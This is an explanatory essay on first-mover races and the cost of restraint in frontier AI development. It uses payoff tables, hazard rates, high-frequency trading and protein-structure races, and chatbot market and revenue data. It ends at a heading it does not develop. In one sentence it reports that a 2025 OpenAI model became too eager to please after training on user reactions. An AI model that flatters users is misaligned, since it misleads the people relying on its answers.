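# First-mover races and the cost of restraint in AI development

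## What a first-mover race is and when it hurts everyone in it

A first-mover race is a contest in which competitors speed up because the reward depends on who arrives first. Patent law is designed to create such races. One inventor gets the exclusive right, and a rival who files the same invention a month later usually gets nothing. Companies race similarly for customers, and scientists for credit. The prize is whatever the winner gains over the others. Economists call a lasting gain from arriving early a first-mover advantage.

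The idea is central to arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Testing these models and making them safe takes time, during which a competitor may launch first. Restraint here means going slower, or spending more on safety, than would maximize a developer's own chance of leading. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe an obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Under some conditions this reasoning is correct but still leaves every firm worse off, and under others it is wrong.

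Not every contest over a new technology is a race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company, but concede that AI may not fit the definition. A latecomer can build on the pioneer's research, see what customers want and wait for regulators to decide. The three, all then at OpenAI, described their analysis as one of "more pessimistic scenarios" with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. They also doubted that an AI race needs a finishing line. Companies may keep competing to stay ahead of one another, and the pressure to hurry lasts as long as the lead is valuable and no company has secured it permanently.

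### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two AI labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. At equal speed each wins half the time. Haste can bring on a shared disaster, a harm that one competitor causes and that destroys value for all of them; in this case it wipes out the prize. The chance of disaster is zero if both labs are careful, 30 percent if one is fast and 40 percent if both are. (The numbers are arbitrary. Only their order matters much.)

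If both labs are careful, each gets 50 on average. If both rush, each gets 30, because the prize survives 60 percent of the time and each lab then wins it half the time. Both labs are therefore better off when both are careful, however large the first-mover advantage is.

The advantage matters when the labs choose differently. Let a fast lab beat a careful one 90 percent of the time. The prize survives with probability 70 percent, so the fast lab gets 0.7 × 90 = 63 on average and the careful lab 0.7 × 10 = 7. Smaller advantages give these payoffs:

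| Chance that a fast lab beats a careful one | Fast lab gets | Careful lab gets | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 | 7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 65% | 45.5 | 24.5 | Assurance game |
| 55% | 38.5 | 31.5 | No dilemma |

At 90 percent, a lab with a careful rival gets 63 from speed and 50 from care. With a fast rival, it gets 30 from speed and 7 from care. Speed is better either way, so both labs race and get 30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer joint restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) requires the payoffs to rank, from highest to lowest, as lone defection, joint cooperation, joint defection and lone cooperation. Here they are 63, 50, 30 and 7. Joint speed is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its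 own choice alone, even when the result is bad for everyone.

If a fast lab beats a careful one 65 percent of the time, a lab no longer gains by racing against a careful rival, since speed yields 45.5 and care yields 50. Against a fast rival, care yields only 24.5 and speed yields 30. Each lab therefore prefers restraint if, and only if, it expects the other to show it, which game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt. The game has two Nash equilibria, joint care and joint speed, and the labs' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Askell and colleagues give the rule for one lab's choice. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, care yields *p* × 50 + (1 − *p*) × 24.5 on average, and speed yields *p* × 45.5 + (1 − *p*) × 30. Care has the higher expected payoff once *p* passes 55 percent. This threshold is sensitive to the fast lab's chance of winning.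 It falls to 20 percent if that chance is 60 percent, and rises to about 97 percent if it is 71 percent.

If a fast lab beats a careful one 55 percent of the time, each lab does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, a lab gets 50 by being careful and 38.5 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it gets 31.5 by being careful and 30 by being fast. Moving first is still an advantage, but too small to make up for the added chance that nobody gets the prize.

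The chances of disaster are the same in all three versions. Only the advantage of speed differs, and the game changes when that advantage passes about 57 percent and again at about 71 percent. In the assurance game, believable news that the rival is being careful can be enough to make a lab careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma that news doesn't help, because a lab that is certain of its rival's care still gets 63 by going fast and only 50 by being careful, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty on fast labs of between 13 and 23 would turn the 90 percent version into an assurance game, and a penalty above 23 would make care the better choice for a lab whatever its rival does.

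Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, which people dispute. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the best humans in every cognitive field). That view assigns 4 to racing alone, 3 to joint restraint, 2 to joint racing and 0 to lone restraint, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. They reject this view, arguing that it understates the danger to the winner and probably overstates what the winner gets. They add that a competitor can influence whether its opponent races, which a table of one-off choices doesn't show. Labs also choose their speed repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues note that the threat of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt.

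### Who pays for speed, and when

In the 90 percent version, a lab that switches from care to speed against a careful rival gains 13. Its rival loses 43, so the two together are 30 worse off, but the lab that switched has no selfish reason to mind. Economists call the harm a choice does to others an external cost. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to AI labs and calls it a "hazard externality". Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

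The payoffs in the table cover only the labs, but a product can also harm people who never chose to buy it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Damages can shift some of the cost of such harm back onto the manufacturer. They work less well for a very large disaster, because a company cannot pay out more than it has and so may give the worst outcomes too little weight. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies bear more of the harm.

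The example also treats the danger as a single draw, but a real danger would build up over months. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's simple case, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a probability of about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because the disaster can happen only once. Likewise, the 30 percent chance in the example corresponds to roughly 3 percent a month for a year. A lab running that risk would get through its first three months without a disaster about nine times in ten. During that time it could gain customers and revenue and appear to have been right to hurry.

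Hazard rates also complicate the case for going slowly, because slower development means more months of exposure. In Gan's model, a delay reduces the total danger only when the safety knowledge researchers gain in the extra months outweighs the extra exposure.

### Two meanings of costly restraint

People who say that restraint is costly may mean either of two things, and the evidence for one is no evidence for the other.

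The "cost of restraint" may mean the loss to one developer that slows alone. When both labs are fast and the first-mover advantage is 90 percent, a lab that switches to care lowers the chance of disaster only from 40 to 30 percent. Its payoff drops from 30 to 7, a loss of 23, while its rival's rises from 30 to 63, so the two together gain 10. With a 65 percent advantage, the lab that switches loses 5.5, and with 55 percent it gains 1.5. The loss depends on the first-mover advantage and could be close to zero.

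The other drawback of restraint is that the benefits of AI arrive later, even when all developers slow together and nobody loses a place in the race. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this loss very large. Some 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that success would give them about 1,400. On those assumptions, launching immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. When he also assumes that safety improves with time, the best delay is usually still less than ten years.

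The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom also counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that in his 2003 paper he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile once he counted future generations.

Both costs can apply at once. Suppose that joint care delays the product and reduces the prize by 10, so each lab gets 45 instead of 50. In the 65 percent version, a fast lab facing a careful one gets 45.5, which is now more than it would get if both were careful, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If waiting instead destroys more than 40 percent of the prize, the labs do better when both race than when both slow down, and they have no shared problem to solve. The public still has a problem, because it faces a 40 percent chance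 of disaster.

Competition can also hurt the competitors while benefiting everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which companies would love to end but which is mostly good for their customers. An agreement among rivals to go slower therefore needs a better justification than the fact that they would all like it.

### Moving early to forestall a rival

A race can waste the prize even if it causes no disaster. The classic account is *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). Preemption means moving early only to forestall a rival. In the paper's model, two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time, so each has a reason to wait. Each also has a reason to go first, because the first adopter earns extra profit until the other follows.

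Suppose a firm that was sure of going first would do best to adopt a new technology in December. If it plans on December, its rival does better by adopting in late November, and the first firm then does better by going slightly before that. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, follows this reasoning back until it stops, at the date when leading is no more profitable than following. Adopting that early uses up the whole advantage of being first. Hoppe notes that both firms may be worse off than if one of them could have credibly promised not to preempt the other. Customers may not mind, since they get the technology earlier.

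The result holds only if neither firm can commit to a date and each sees and answers the other's move almost at once. In an older model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, the firms commit to their dates in advance, and the leader keeps its higher profit. Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception, in which both firms can wait and adopt late together if the gain from preemption is small enough. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) restates the condition as requiring some late joint date that is at least as profitable for each firm as any earlier lead would be. This is close to the assurance game, since rushing and waiting together are both equilibria.

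When a rival can learn from the pioneer's experience whether the technology works, each firm may prefer the other to go first, and the race turns into a waiting game. Hoppe found that a slight fall in the odds that the technology is profitable can even raise both firms' expected profits, because it removes their reason to preempt each other.

### Four questions for any race

To tell which of these situations a real race resembles, one needs answers to four questions.

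1. **What is arriving first worth?** The relevant figure is the gain over arriving second and how long it lasts, which can be small even in an enormous market.

2. **When does harm show, and who bears it?** Harm that appears before launch, or that falls on the company responsible, discourages haste by itself. Late harm to outsiders does so only if a regulator, a court or the company's own conscience brings it into the decision.

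3. **How fast do rivals respond?** Response time is the time a competitor takes to notice a rival's move, decide and act. Fudenberg and Koh show why it matters for joint restraint: if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that breaks ranks can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and a longer lag makes the breach more attractive.

4. **Would all gain by slowing together?** The answer depends on how much danger the delay removes, what the delay costs, and whom "all" includes. In Gan's model a common rule, a limit on speed that binds every competitor at once, is set to maximise the joint payoff of the labs. Customers' benefits and the losses of everyone outside the labs do not enter the sum.

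## Two measured races outside AI, in share trading and protein structures

Economists have closely measured first-mover races in two fields with good records of the losers. One is high-frequency trading, in which firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and the first to react to a price change takes the profit. The other is structural biology, where teams compete to be the first to publish the shape of a protein. Trading firms spend heavily on speed that gives none of them a lasting lead, while biologists rush the most important projects and do them less well.

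### How a stale price creates a prize

A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called the limit order book. The exchange's computer processes incoming messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame this rule for the race in high-frequency trading.

The main example in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* is a pair of investments that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York. Their prices move almost together over a minute, but hardly at all together over a few milliseconds (thousandths of a second). The paper's 2013 version gives the correlation between their price changes in 2011 as 0.98 over a minute, 0.09 over ten milliseconds and less than 0.01 over one. Distance explains some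 of this, because light needs about four milliseconds to travel between the two cities. It can't explain all of it, because the shares of Exxon Mobil and Chevron trade in the same place and their prices also hardly move together over such short intervals.

For a few milliseconds, anyone watching the Chicago price knows where the New York price is about to go. Suppose the fund is worth $100.00 and a trading firm has a standing offer to sell it at $100.02. The Chicago price then jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.10.

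1. The firm's offer is stale. Anyone who buys at $100.02 makes eight cents at the firm's expense.
2. The firm sees the jump and sends the exchange a message to cancel the offer.
3. Every other fast firm sees the same jump and sends a message to buy at the old price. Budish and his co-authors call this sniping.
4. The exchange handles whichever message arrives first.

No firm here has private information or better equipment. But only one message can save the firm with the stale offer, and many can hurt it. If *N* firms are equally fast, that firm loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or nine times in ten when there are ten firms.

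Firms that post offers must recover these losses somehow, and they do it by charging everyone else a little more to trade. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, a set of lecture slides, gives the condition under which they break even:

*a* × *h* = *b* × P(*J* > *h*) × E(*J* − *h* | *J* > *h*)

Here *h* is the markup on each trade (half the gap between the buying and selling prices), *a* is the rate at which ordinary investors arrive, *b* is the rate at which the fund's value jumps, and *J* is the size of a jump. The left side is what investors pay in markups, and the right side is what snipers could take from stale offers, counting only jumps large enough to be worth sniping.

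In an invented example, four investors arrive each minute to trade one share each, and the share's value jumps by ten cents once a minute. The condition becomes 4*h* = 10 − *h*, so the markup *h* is two cents. Together the investors pay eight cents a minute, which is the prize.

The equation doesn't include the firms' speed. If every firm becomes ten times faster, the stale offer stands for a tenth of the time, but one message still arrives first and its sender still profits. The data fit this. In 2005, the correlation between Chicago and New York prices reached 0.5 only over intervals of 2,627 milliseconds. The interval shrank every year, and by 2011, 142 milliseconds was enough. According to Budish, though, the profits from the price gaps looked roughly constant over those seven years, despite the spending on speed.

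### Why each firm still buys the equipment

Suppose four firms share the eight cents, and faster equipment costs each of them 1.6 cents a minute. If none of them buys it, each makes two cents. A firm that buys it alone wins every time and makes 6.4 cents, while the other three make nothing. If all four buy it, they are equally fast again and each makes 0.4 cents. A firm that refuses while the other three buy makes nothing. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

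That 0.4 cents of profit then attracts a fifth firm. Each of the five earns 1.6 cents, exactly what its equipment costs, so the whole eight-cent prize goes on equipment. Halving the price of equipment doesn't reduce total spending, because ten firms can then afford to compete and together they still spend eight cents. More generally, in Budish's model the prize, the spending on speed and the cost to investors are the same sum.

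In 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable was soon obsolete, and by 2023 trading firms commonly measured their leads in millionths or even billionths of a second.

If the four firms agreed not to buy faster equipment, each would be left with two cents instead of 0.4. Investors would not benefit. The markup would stay at two cents, because firms that are all equally slow can snipe stale offers as well as fast ones can. The agreement would save only what the firms waste on racing. To help investors, someone would have to remove the profit from sniping.

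### Finding the losers in the exchange's messages

The model gives little information about how often real firms race or how much money is involved. Ordinary market data can't show this, because the order book records completed trades and so includes the winner of a race but not the firms that were a few millionths of a second too late. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained the messages that firms send to the exchange, including failed ones. A failed attempt to buy an offer that has just gone, or to cancel one that somebody has just taken, shows that a firm lost a race.

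The messages came from the London Stock Exchange. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. The sample covered every share in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, which covers the biggest companies, or roughly 500 per share in a London trading day. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, but together they made up about 20 percent of all trading volume.

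The average race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest step by which a price can move. The sums add up because there are so many races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together they work like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on all trading, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. They also attribute about a third of price impact to races, price impact being the amount by which prices move against whoever took the other side of a trade. They estimate that ending the races would make trading 17 percent cheaper, and that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets.

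The $5 billion figure is extrapolated from one exchange in one autumn, and it leaves out futures, government bonds, currencies and commodities, where Budish lists dozens of similar pairs. More importantly, it measures the prize rather than what firms spent to win it. The two are equal in the model only because new firms keep entering until nobody makes a profit. In London, the top six firms accounted for over 80 percent of race wins and losses, which doesn't look much like free entry. So some of the money may well be profit for those six rather than waste, though investors pay it either way.

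The study has a narrower use as evidence about AI. It shows that competitors can keep paying for speed when the average lead is tiny and the next race is a minute away. But a trading firm that loses can try again almost at once, and the harm is a small charge that shows up in prices straight away. The London data include no single prize that settles a firm's future and no danger that builds up unseen, so they can't show how an AI developer would weigh either one.

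### Auctions ten times a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose changing the rule that creates the prize. In their "frequent batch auctions", the exchange would collect messages for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, instead of handling them one by one. It would then run an auction in which everyone trades at the single price that balances supply and demand.

This removes the prize for being fastest in two ways. First, a firm with a stale offer normally has time to cancel it before the auction. Being 5 millionths of a second faster than that firm helps a sniper only if the news arrives in the last 5 millionths of a second before the auction, or about one time in 20,000 if news is equally likely at any moment. Second, if a stale offer does survive, several firms compete for it on price, and the highest bidder gets it. Their bids push the price towards the fund's new value, so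 the profit that used to go to the fastest firm goes to the seller.

Officials showed little enthusiasm for frequent batching. The summary of a 2012 report on computer trading by the British government's science office called it "unrealistic and draconian". Budish and colleagues complained in the 2013 version of their paper that the report gave little explanation for this, although one of its own background papers had made the case for the idea. Regulators had paid more attention to taxes on transactions, fees for excessive orders and minimum resting times, which force a firm to leave an offer standing for a while. The three economists thought these measures missed the core problem. A minimum resting time could even make it worse, since a firm that cannot cancel a stale offer is an easier target.

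Auctions face stronger objections than the one in the government report. The same shares trade on several exchanges, so if only one exchange switches to auctions, firms can keep racing at the others. Exchanges also may not want to switch. Modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees, according to a summary of a talk by Budish published by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an American venture capital firm. An exchange that ended the race would give up part of its own income. The 17 percent saving is also estimated from races under the old rule, and firms might behave differently under a new one.

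A batch auction also cancels only leads shorter than its interval. A firm that is a fifth of a second ahead still profits. The auction's designer has to know roughly how big the useless leads are and control when everyone trades. An exchange has that control, but nobody yet has a comparable position in AI development.

### Why the most promising proteins get the least careful work

Proteins carry out many of the functions of cells, and their shape largely determines what they can do. Structural biologists work out these shapes by experiment and computation. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new research, credits the field with more than a dozen Nobel Prizes and with advances in drugs and vaccines, including those for COVID-19. Journals and funders generally require scientists to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

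The archive also includes objective measures of quality for every structure, which is rare in science. A familiar one is resolution, the finest detail that the experimental data can show. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures to test whether competition to publish first makes research worse.

They begin with a model in which scientists choose whether to take up a project and how long to work on it. Another month of work improves the result but also gives rivals another month to publish first. A scientist stops when the improvement is no longer worth the risk. Projects with the greatest potential attract the most competitors, so the risk is highest there and scientists stop soonest. Without rivals, one would expect scientists to work longest on these projects, because extra care is worth most on the structures that matter most. The data could therefore easily have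 contradicted the model's prediction.

To test it, Hill and Stein needed a measure of potential that didn't depend on how well the work was done. They used what was known about the protein before the work began to estimate how much reputation a scientist could have expected to gain. They didn't use the attention a structure eventually received, because careless work may itself reduce the attention paid to the structure of an important protein.

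As predicted, structures with more potential drew more competition, took less time and were of lower quality. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, where Hill teaches, reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than scientists working on lower-priority proteins, and that the quality was significantly lower.

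Important proteins may be harder to work with, which could give them worse structures even without a race, although it would be odd for harder projects to take less time. To test this explanation, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose scientists are paid to work out structures in bulk and so have less at stake in publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these groups' work should also be worse on high-potential proteins, by about as much as everyone else's. Hill and Stein found that potential was less strongly linked to both speed and quality in these groups.

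This is good evidence that the race causes some of the harm, but nobody assigned scientists to structural genomics at random, and the groups may differ from university laboratories in equipment, methods or choice of protein. The link was also weaker in these groups but still present, which could be because some proteins are harder to work with or because these scientists also care about priority, though less.

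Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Spread over half a century, that is roughly $30 million to $180 million a year, far less than the $5 billion at stake in share trading. But the two sums measure different things, because the protein figure is the cost of improving the structures and doesn't necessarily include what a drug developer loses by relying on a poor structure before it is improved.

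The gains from slowing down would also go to different people in the two races. Among trading firms, a joint slowdown saves the firms money and leaves investors no better or worse off. Among biologists, it would mostly benefit the people who use the structures, though they would have to wait up to two months longer. Somebody who wants to build on a structure for years will prefer to wait for a better one, but somebody designing a vaccine during an epidemic may prefer a rough one now.

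The protein race resembles the feared AI race more closely than share trading does, because competitors save time by leaving out work that would have improved the product. But an AI race may lack the protein race's means of catching and correcting poor work. The archive scores every structure on the same scales and keeps it open to inspection, and another team can redo a poor one. A study of finished structures can't show how much safety testing an AI developer would skip under pressure, or whether anyone would find any resulting faults before they did damage.

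### What it costs to come second

Scientists rush because they fear being scooped, meaning that a rival publishes the same discovery first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much scientists lose when this happens, also using data from the Protein Data Bank. Teams usually deposit a structure before their paper comes out, so the archive holds the finished work of both the winner and the team that came second, much as the London messages include the orders that failed.

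Scooped teams were less likely to publish in a top journal, and their work received 21 percent fewer citations, but they kept most of the reward. In an earlier draft of *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein (2023) wrote that these contests are not winner-take-all, and reported that scooped teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. The estimates may miss some of the worst losses, because a team that saw a rival's paper and abandoned its project before depositing anything would not be in the archive.

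The researchers whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a scooped project to get 59 percent fewer citations, nearly three times the true penalty. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight.

A mistake of this size can change what a team does. Suppose that one more month of work would earn a paper 4 percent more citations. If being scooped costs 21 percent, the month is worth taking unless the chance that a rival publishes during it is above about 19 percent. A team that believes the cost is 59 percent will hurry as soon as that chance passes 7 percent. Between those two figures the team rushes only because it has the prize wrong, and accurate information would be enough to slow it down, with no agreement or penalty. (The 4 percent is invented, and citations aren't all that scientists want. A lost place in a top journal may matter more to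 someone looking for a job, in which case some of the haste is reasonable.)

Better information would not stop the trading firms in the earlier example from racing, because they already know exactly what the prize is worth. AI developers could resemble either group. The 21 percent is a loss of citations in one branch of biology, where the runner-up can still publish nearly the same result, so it can't be used to estimate what an AI company loses by launching second. The survey also doesn't show that AI companies exaggerate their own losses. Testing that would require measuring what they have lost by coming second and comparing it with what they believed at the time.

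## What early entry has been worth in the chatbot market

The chatbot market roughly shows how much AI companies lose by coming second. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, and Google and others rushed to release rivals. Four years after its release, ChatGPT still has a huge audience. But the lead in model capability has passed between companies, and Anthropic now raises money on the same scale as OpenAI and may earn about as much. Of OpenAI's early leads in users, capability and access to capital, only its lead in users has clearly lasted.

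### How a lead could sustain itself

The classic explanation for a lasting lead is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed that buyers' expectations can decide which firm wins. People pay more to join a network they expect to be large, which helps to make it large. A rival might have won instead if buyers had expected it to dominate.

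In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur added the effect of luck in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose half of all new users like chatbot A better by 10 points and the other half like chatbot B better by 10 points. Each existing user makes a chatbot 0.01 points more valuable to the next person, and people arrive in random order. Once A happens to be more than 1,000 users ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer B get more value from A, so everyone chooses A from then on, whether or not it is the better product. This result depends on the thousandth user adding as much value as the first. If the gain shrinks as a chatbot grows, A's advantage may never reach 10 points, and both survive.

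A lead can also last without network effects. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), traced early leads to better technology, control of scarce assets, and the expense and effort customers face in switching. They also described advantages for latecomers, who can learn from the pioneer's work and customers and can adopt a new technology while the pioneer is still attached to the old one.

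These ideas suggest seven ways OpenAI's early start in chatbots could have protected it. Each depends on an assumption about chatbots that may not hold.

| Source of advantage | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Network effects | A chatbot is more useful to each person when others use the same one |
| User data | Conversations improve the model, and rivals can't find equally good training material |
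| Switching costs | Changing chatbots costs a user more than a better one is worth |
| Default placement | People keep the assistant that comes with their phone or browser, and the early entrant controls that choice |
| Developer tools | Programs that use one company's models are expensive to move to another's |
| Talent | Good researchers stay with the leader, whatever rivals offer them |
| Investment in computing power | The leader can raise money, and so buy chips, that later entrants can't |

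Pioneers in other product markets have often failed. *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had relied on companies that survived, which made pioneering look safer than it was. Golder and Tellis found that almost half of the pioneers failed, and that the companies leading each market during its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. These early leaders did much better than the pioneers, and ChatGPT may be one of them, since people had been talking to chatbots for decades before 2022. Either way, ChatGPT has been out for only four years, which is a short time to judge by.

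### ChatGPT's lead in users

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. It then claimed 1 billion in August and 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

Estimates of market share differ widely. The marketing agency Graphite used data from Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, to count visits to the largest assistants' websites and apps from July to September 2026. ChatGPT received 81.4 percent of them, Claude 6.8 percent and Google's Gemini 5 percent, according to the Russian-language article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). But in June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) had reported that ChatGPT's share had fallen below half. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026) attributes that finding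 to another analytics company, Sensor Tower.

ChatGPT is very unlikely to have regained 30 points in three months, so the two companies were probably measuring different things. A share of visits gives more weight to people who return many times a day. A count of users would include someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini once for each service. ChatGPT could therefore have most of the visits without having most of the users.

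Network effects probably explain little of this lead. People mostly use chatbots alone, and ChatGPT's answers to one person don't improve when a friend starts using it too. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) contrasts this with social media, where each new member is another person to talk to.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data now gives early entrants less of an advantage than it once did. The case for that advantage is that more users produce more conversations, which a company can use to train a better model, which attracts more users. They say this reasoning fitted older models, which improved mainly by learning from more human writing. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which they give a model hard problems with answers that a computer can check, let it make many attempts, and strengthen whatever reasoning led to correct answers. A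 company with few users can still hire engineers to design those problems. Training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too eager to please. Goldstein and Salib allow that human data could become important again if models have to learn practical jobs such as an electrician's.

ChatGPT built its audience without a phone system or search engine of its own, although default placement should favour Google, which controls both, more than OpenAI. Google's AI-written answers now appear in 62 percent of American searches. Graphite reports them separately from visits to Gemini, so its figures may understate how many people get their answers from Google's AI.

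That leaves brand and habit, which are mild switching costs, as a plausible explanation. But these figures are also consistent with a simpler one, that many people think ChatGPT is the best product.

### What a later entrant could earn

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, a summary of the company's prospectus. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion. The third quarter brought in $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four such quarters would come to about $68 billion.

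OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate of more than $13 billion for 2025 and a March 2026 report in The Information of more than $25 billion in annualized revenue. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the annualized figure near $70 billion. If the Axios figure is right, OpenAI and Anthropic have about the same revenue, although ChatGPT gets 12 times as many visits as Claude.

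The difference arises because most people can use ChatGPT for free, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which pay for the amount they use. The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives a "net revenue retention" of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left.

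Anthropic could hardly have grown as it has if OpenAI's early start had tied businesses to its developer tools. But customers' freedom to switch is also a risk for Anthropic. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that large customers could reduce or end their spending.

Many customers may have added a second model without dropping the first. Goldstein and Salib argue that people will pay for several models indefinitely, because one may write better code while another is better at mathematics. This is plausible, though their evidence on users' preferences is a single Medium post by someone who had tried both ChatGPT and Claude. A survey of how many businesses divide their work between models, and how quickly they move work from one to another, would be much better evidence of how much a developer loses by coming second.

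Anthropic is also only one successful company, so judging late entry by its record alone repeats the mistake that Golder and Tellis found in studies that included only surviving pioneers. Its chatbot came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and its founders already knew how to build large models. Its growth shows that a delay of a few months did not shut it out of the market, but does not show that a company could safely enter now.

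### Seven weeks as the best model

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into a single capability score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models took the lead. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes Epoch AI's data as showing that the lead changed hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counts changes in the leading model, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between companies, over a period that extends past June 2026.

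Some leads are also too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI, which recalculates the scores as it adds tests and models, lists GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The uncertainty in each score is several points, so neither model is clearly ahead.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Yet businesses paid Anthropic nearly $17 billion in a quarter. They may be paying partly for reliability and support, but a few months' difference in capability is probably worth a lot to some of them. If so, the capability race resembles share trading in that each lead is brief and companies keep paying for the next one.

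If a lead lasts seven weeks, a company that holds back its best model for just two months may give up its whole time at the top. How much revenue it loses depends on its customers. ChatGPT's audience kept growing while the lead in capability passed between companies, so OpenAI could probably be second for a while without losing many ordinary users. A company selling to programmers who compare models every month is at greater risk of losing customers.

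If every company released new models half as often, their ranking might change little and each could spend longer on testing. Customers would wait longer for improvements and probably for lower prices. For example, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) that customers sent to its o3 model, and later $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. The extra testing would be worth the delay if it prevented enough harm, but revenue and visitor numbers don't measure that.

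### Is AI a natural monopoly?

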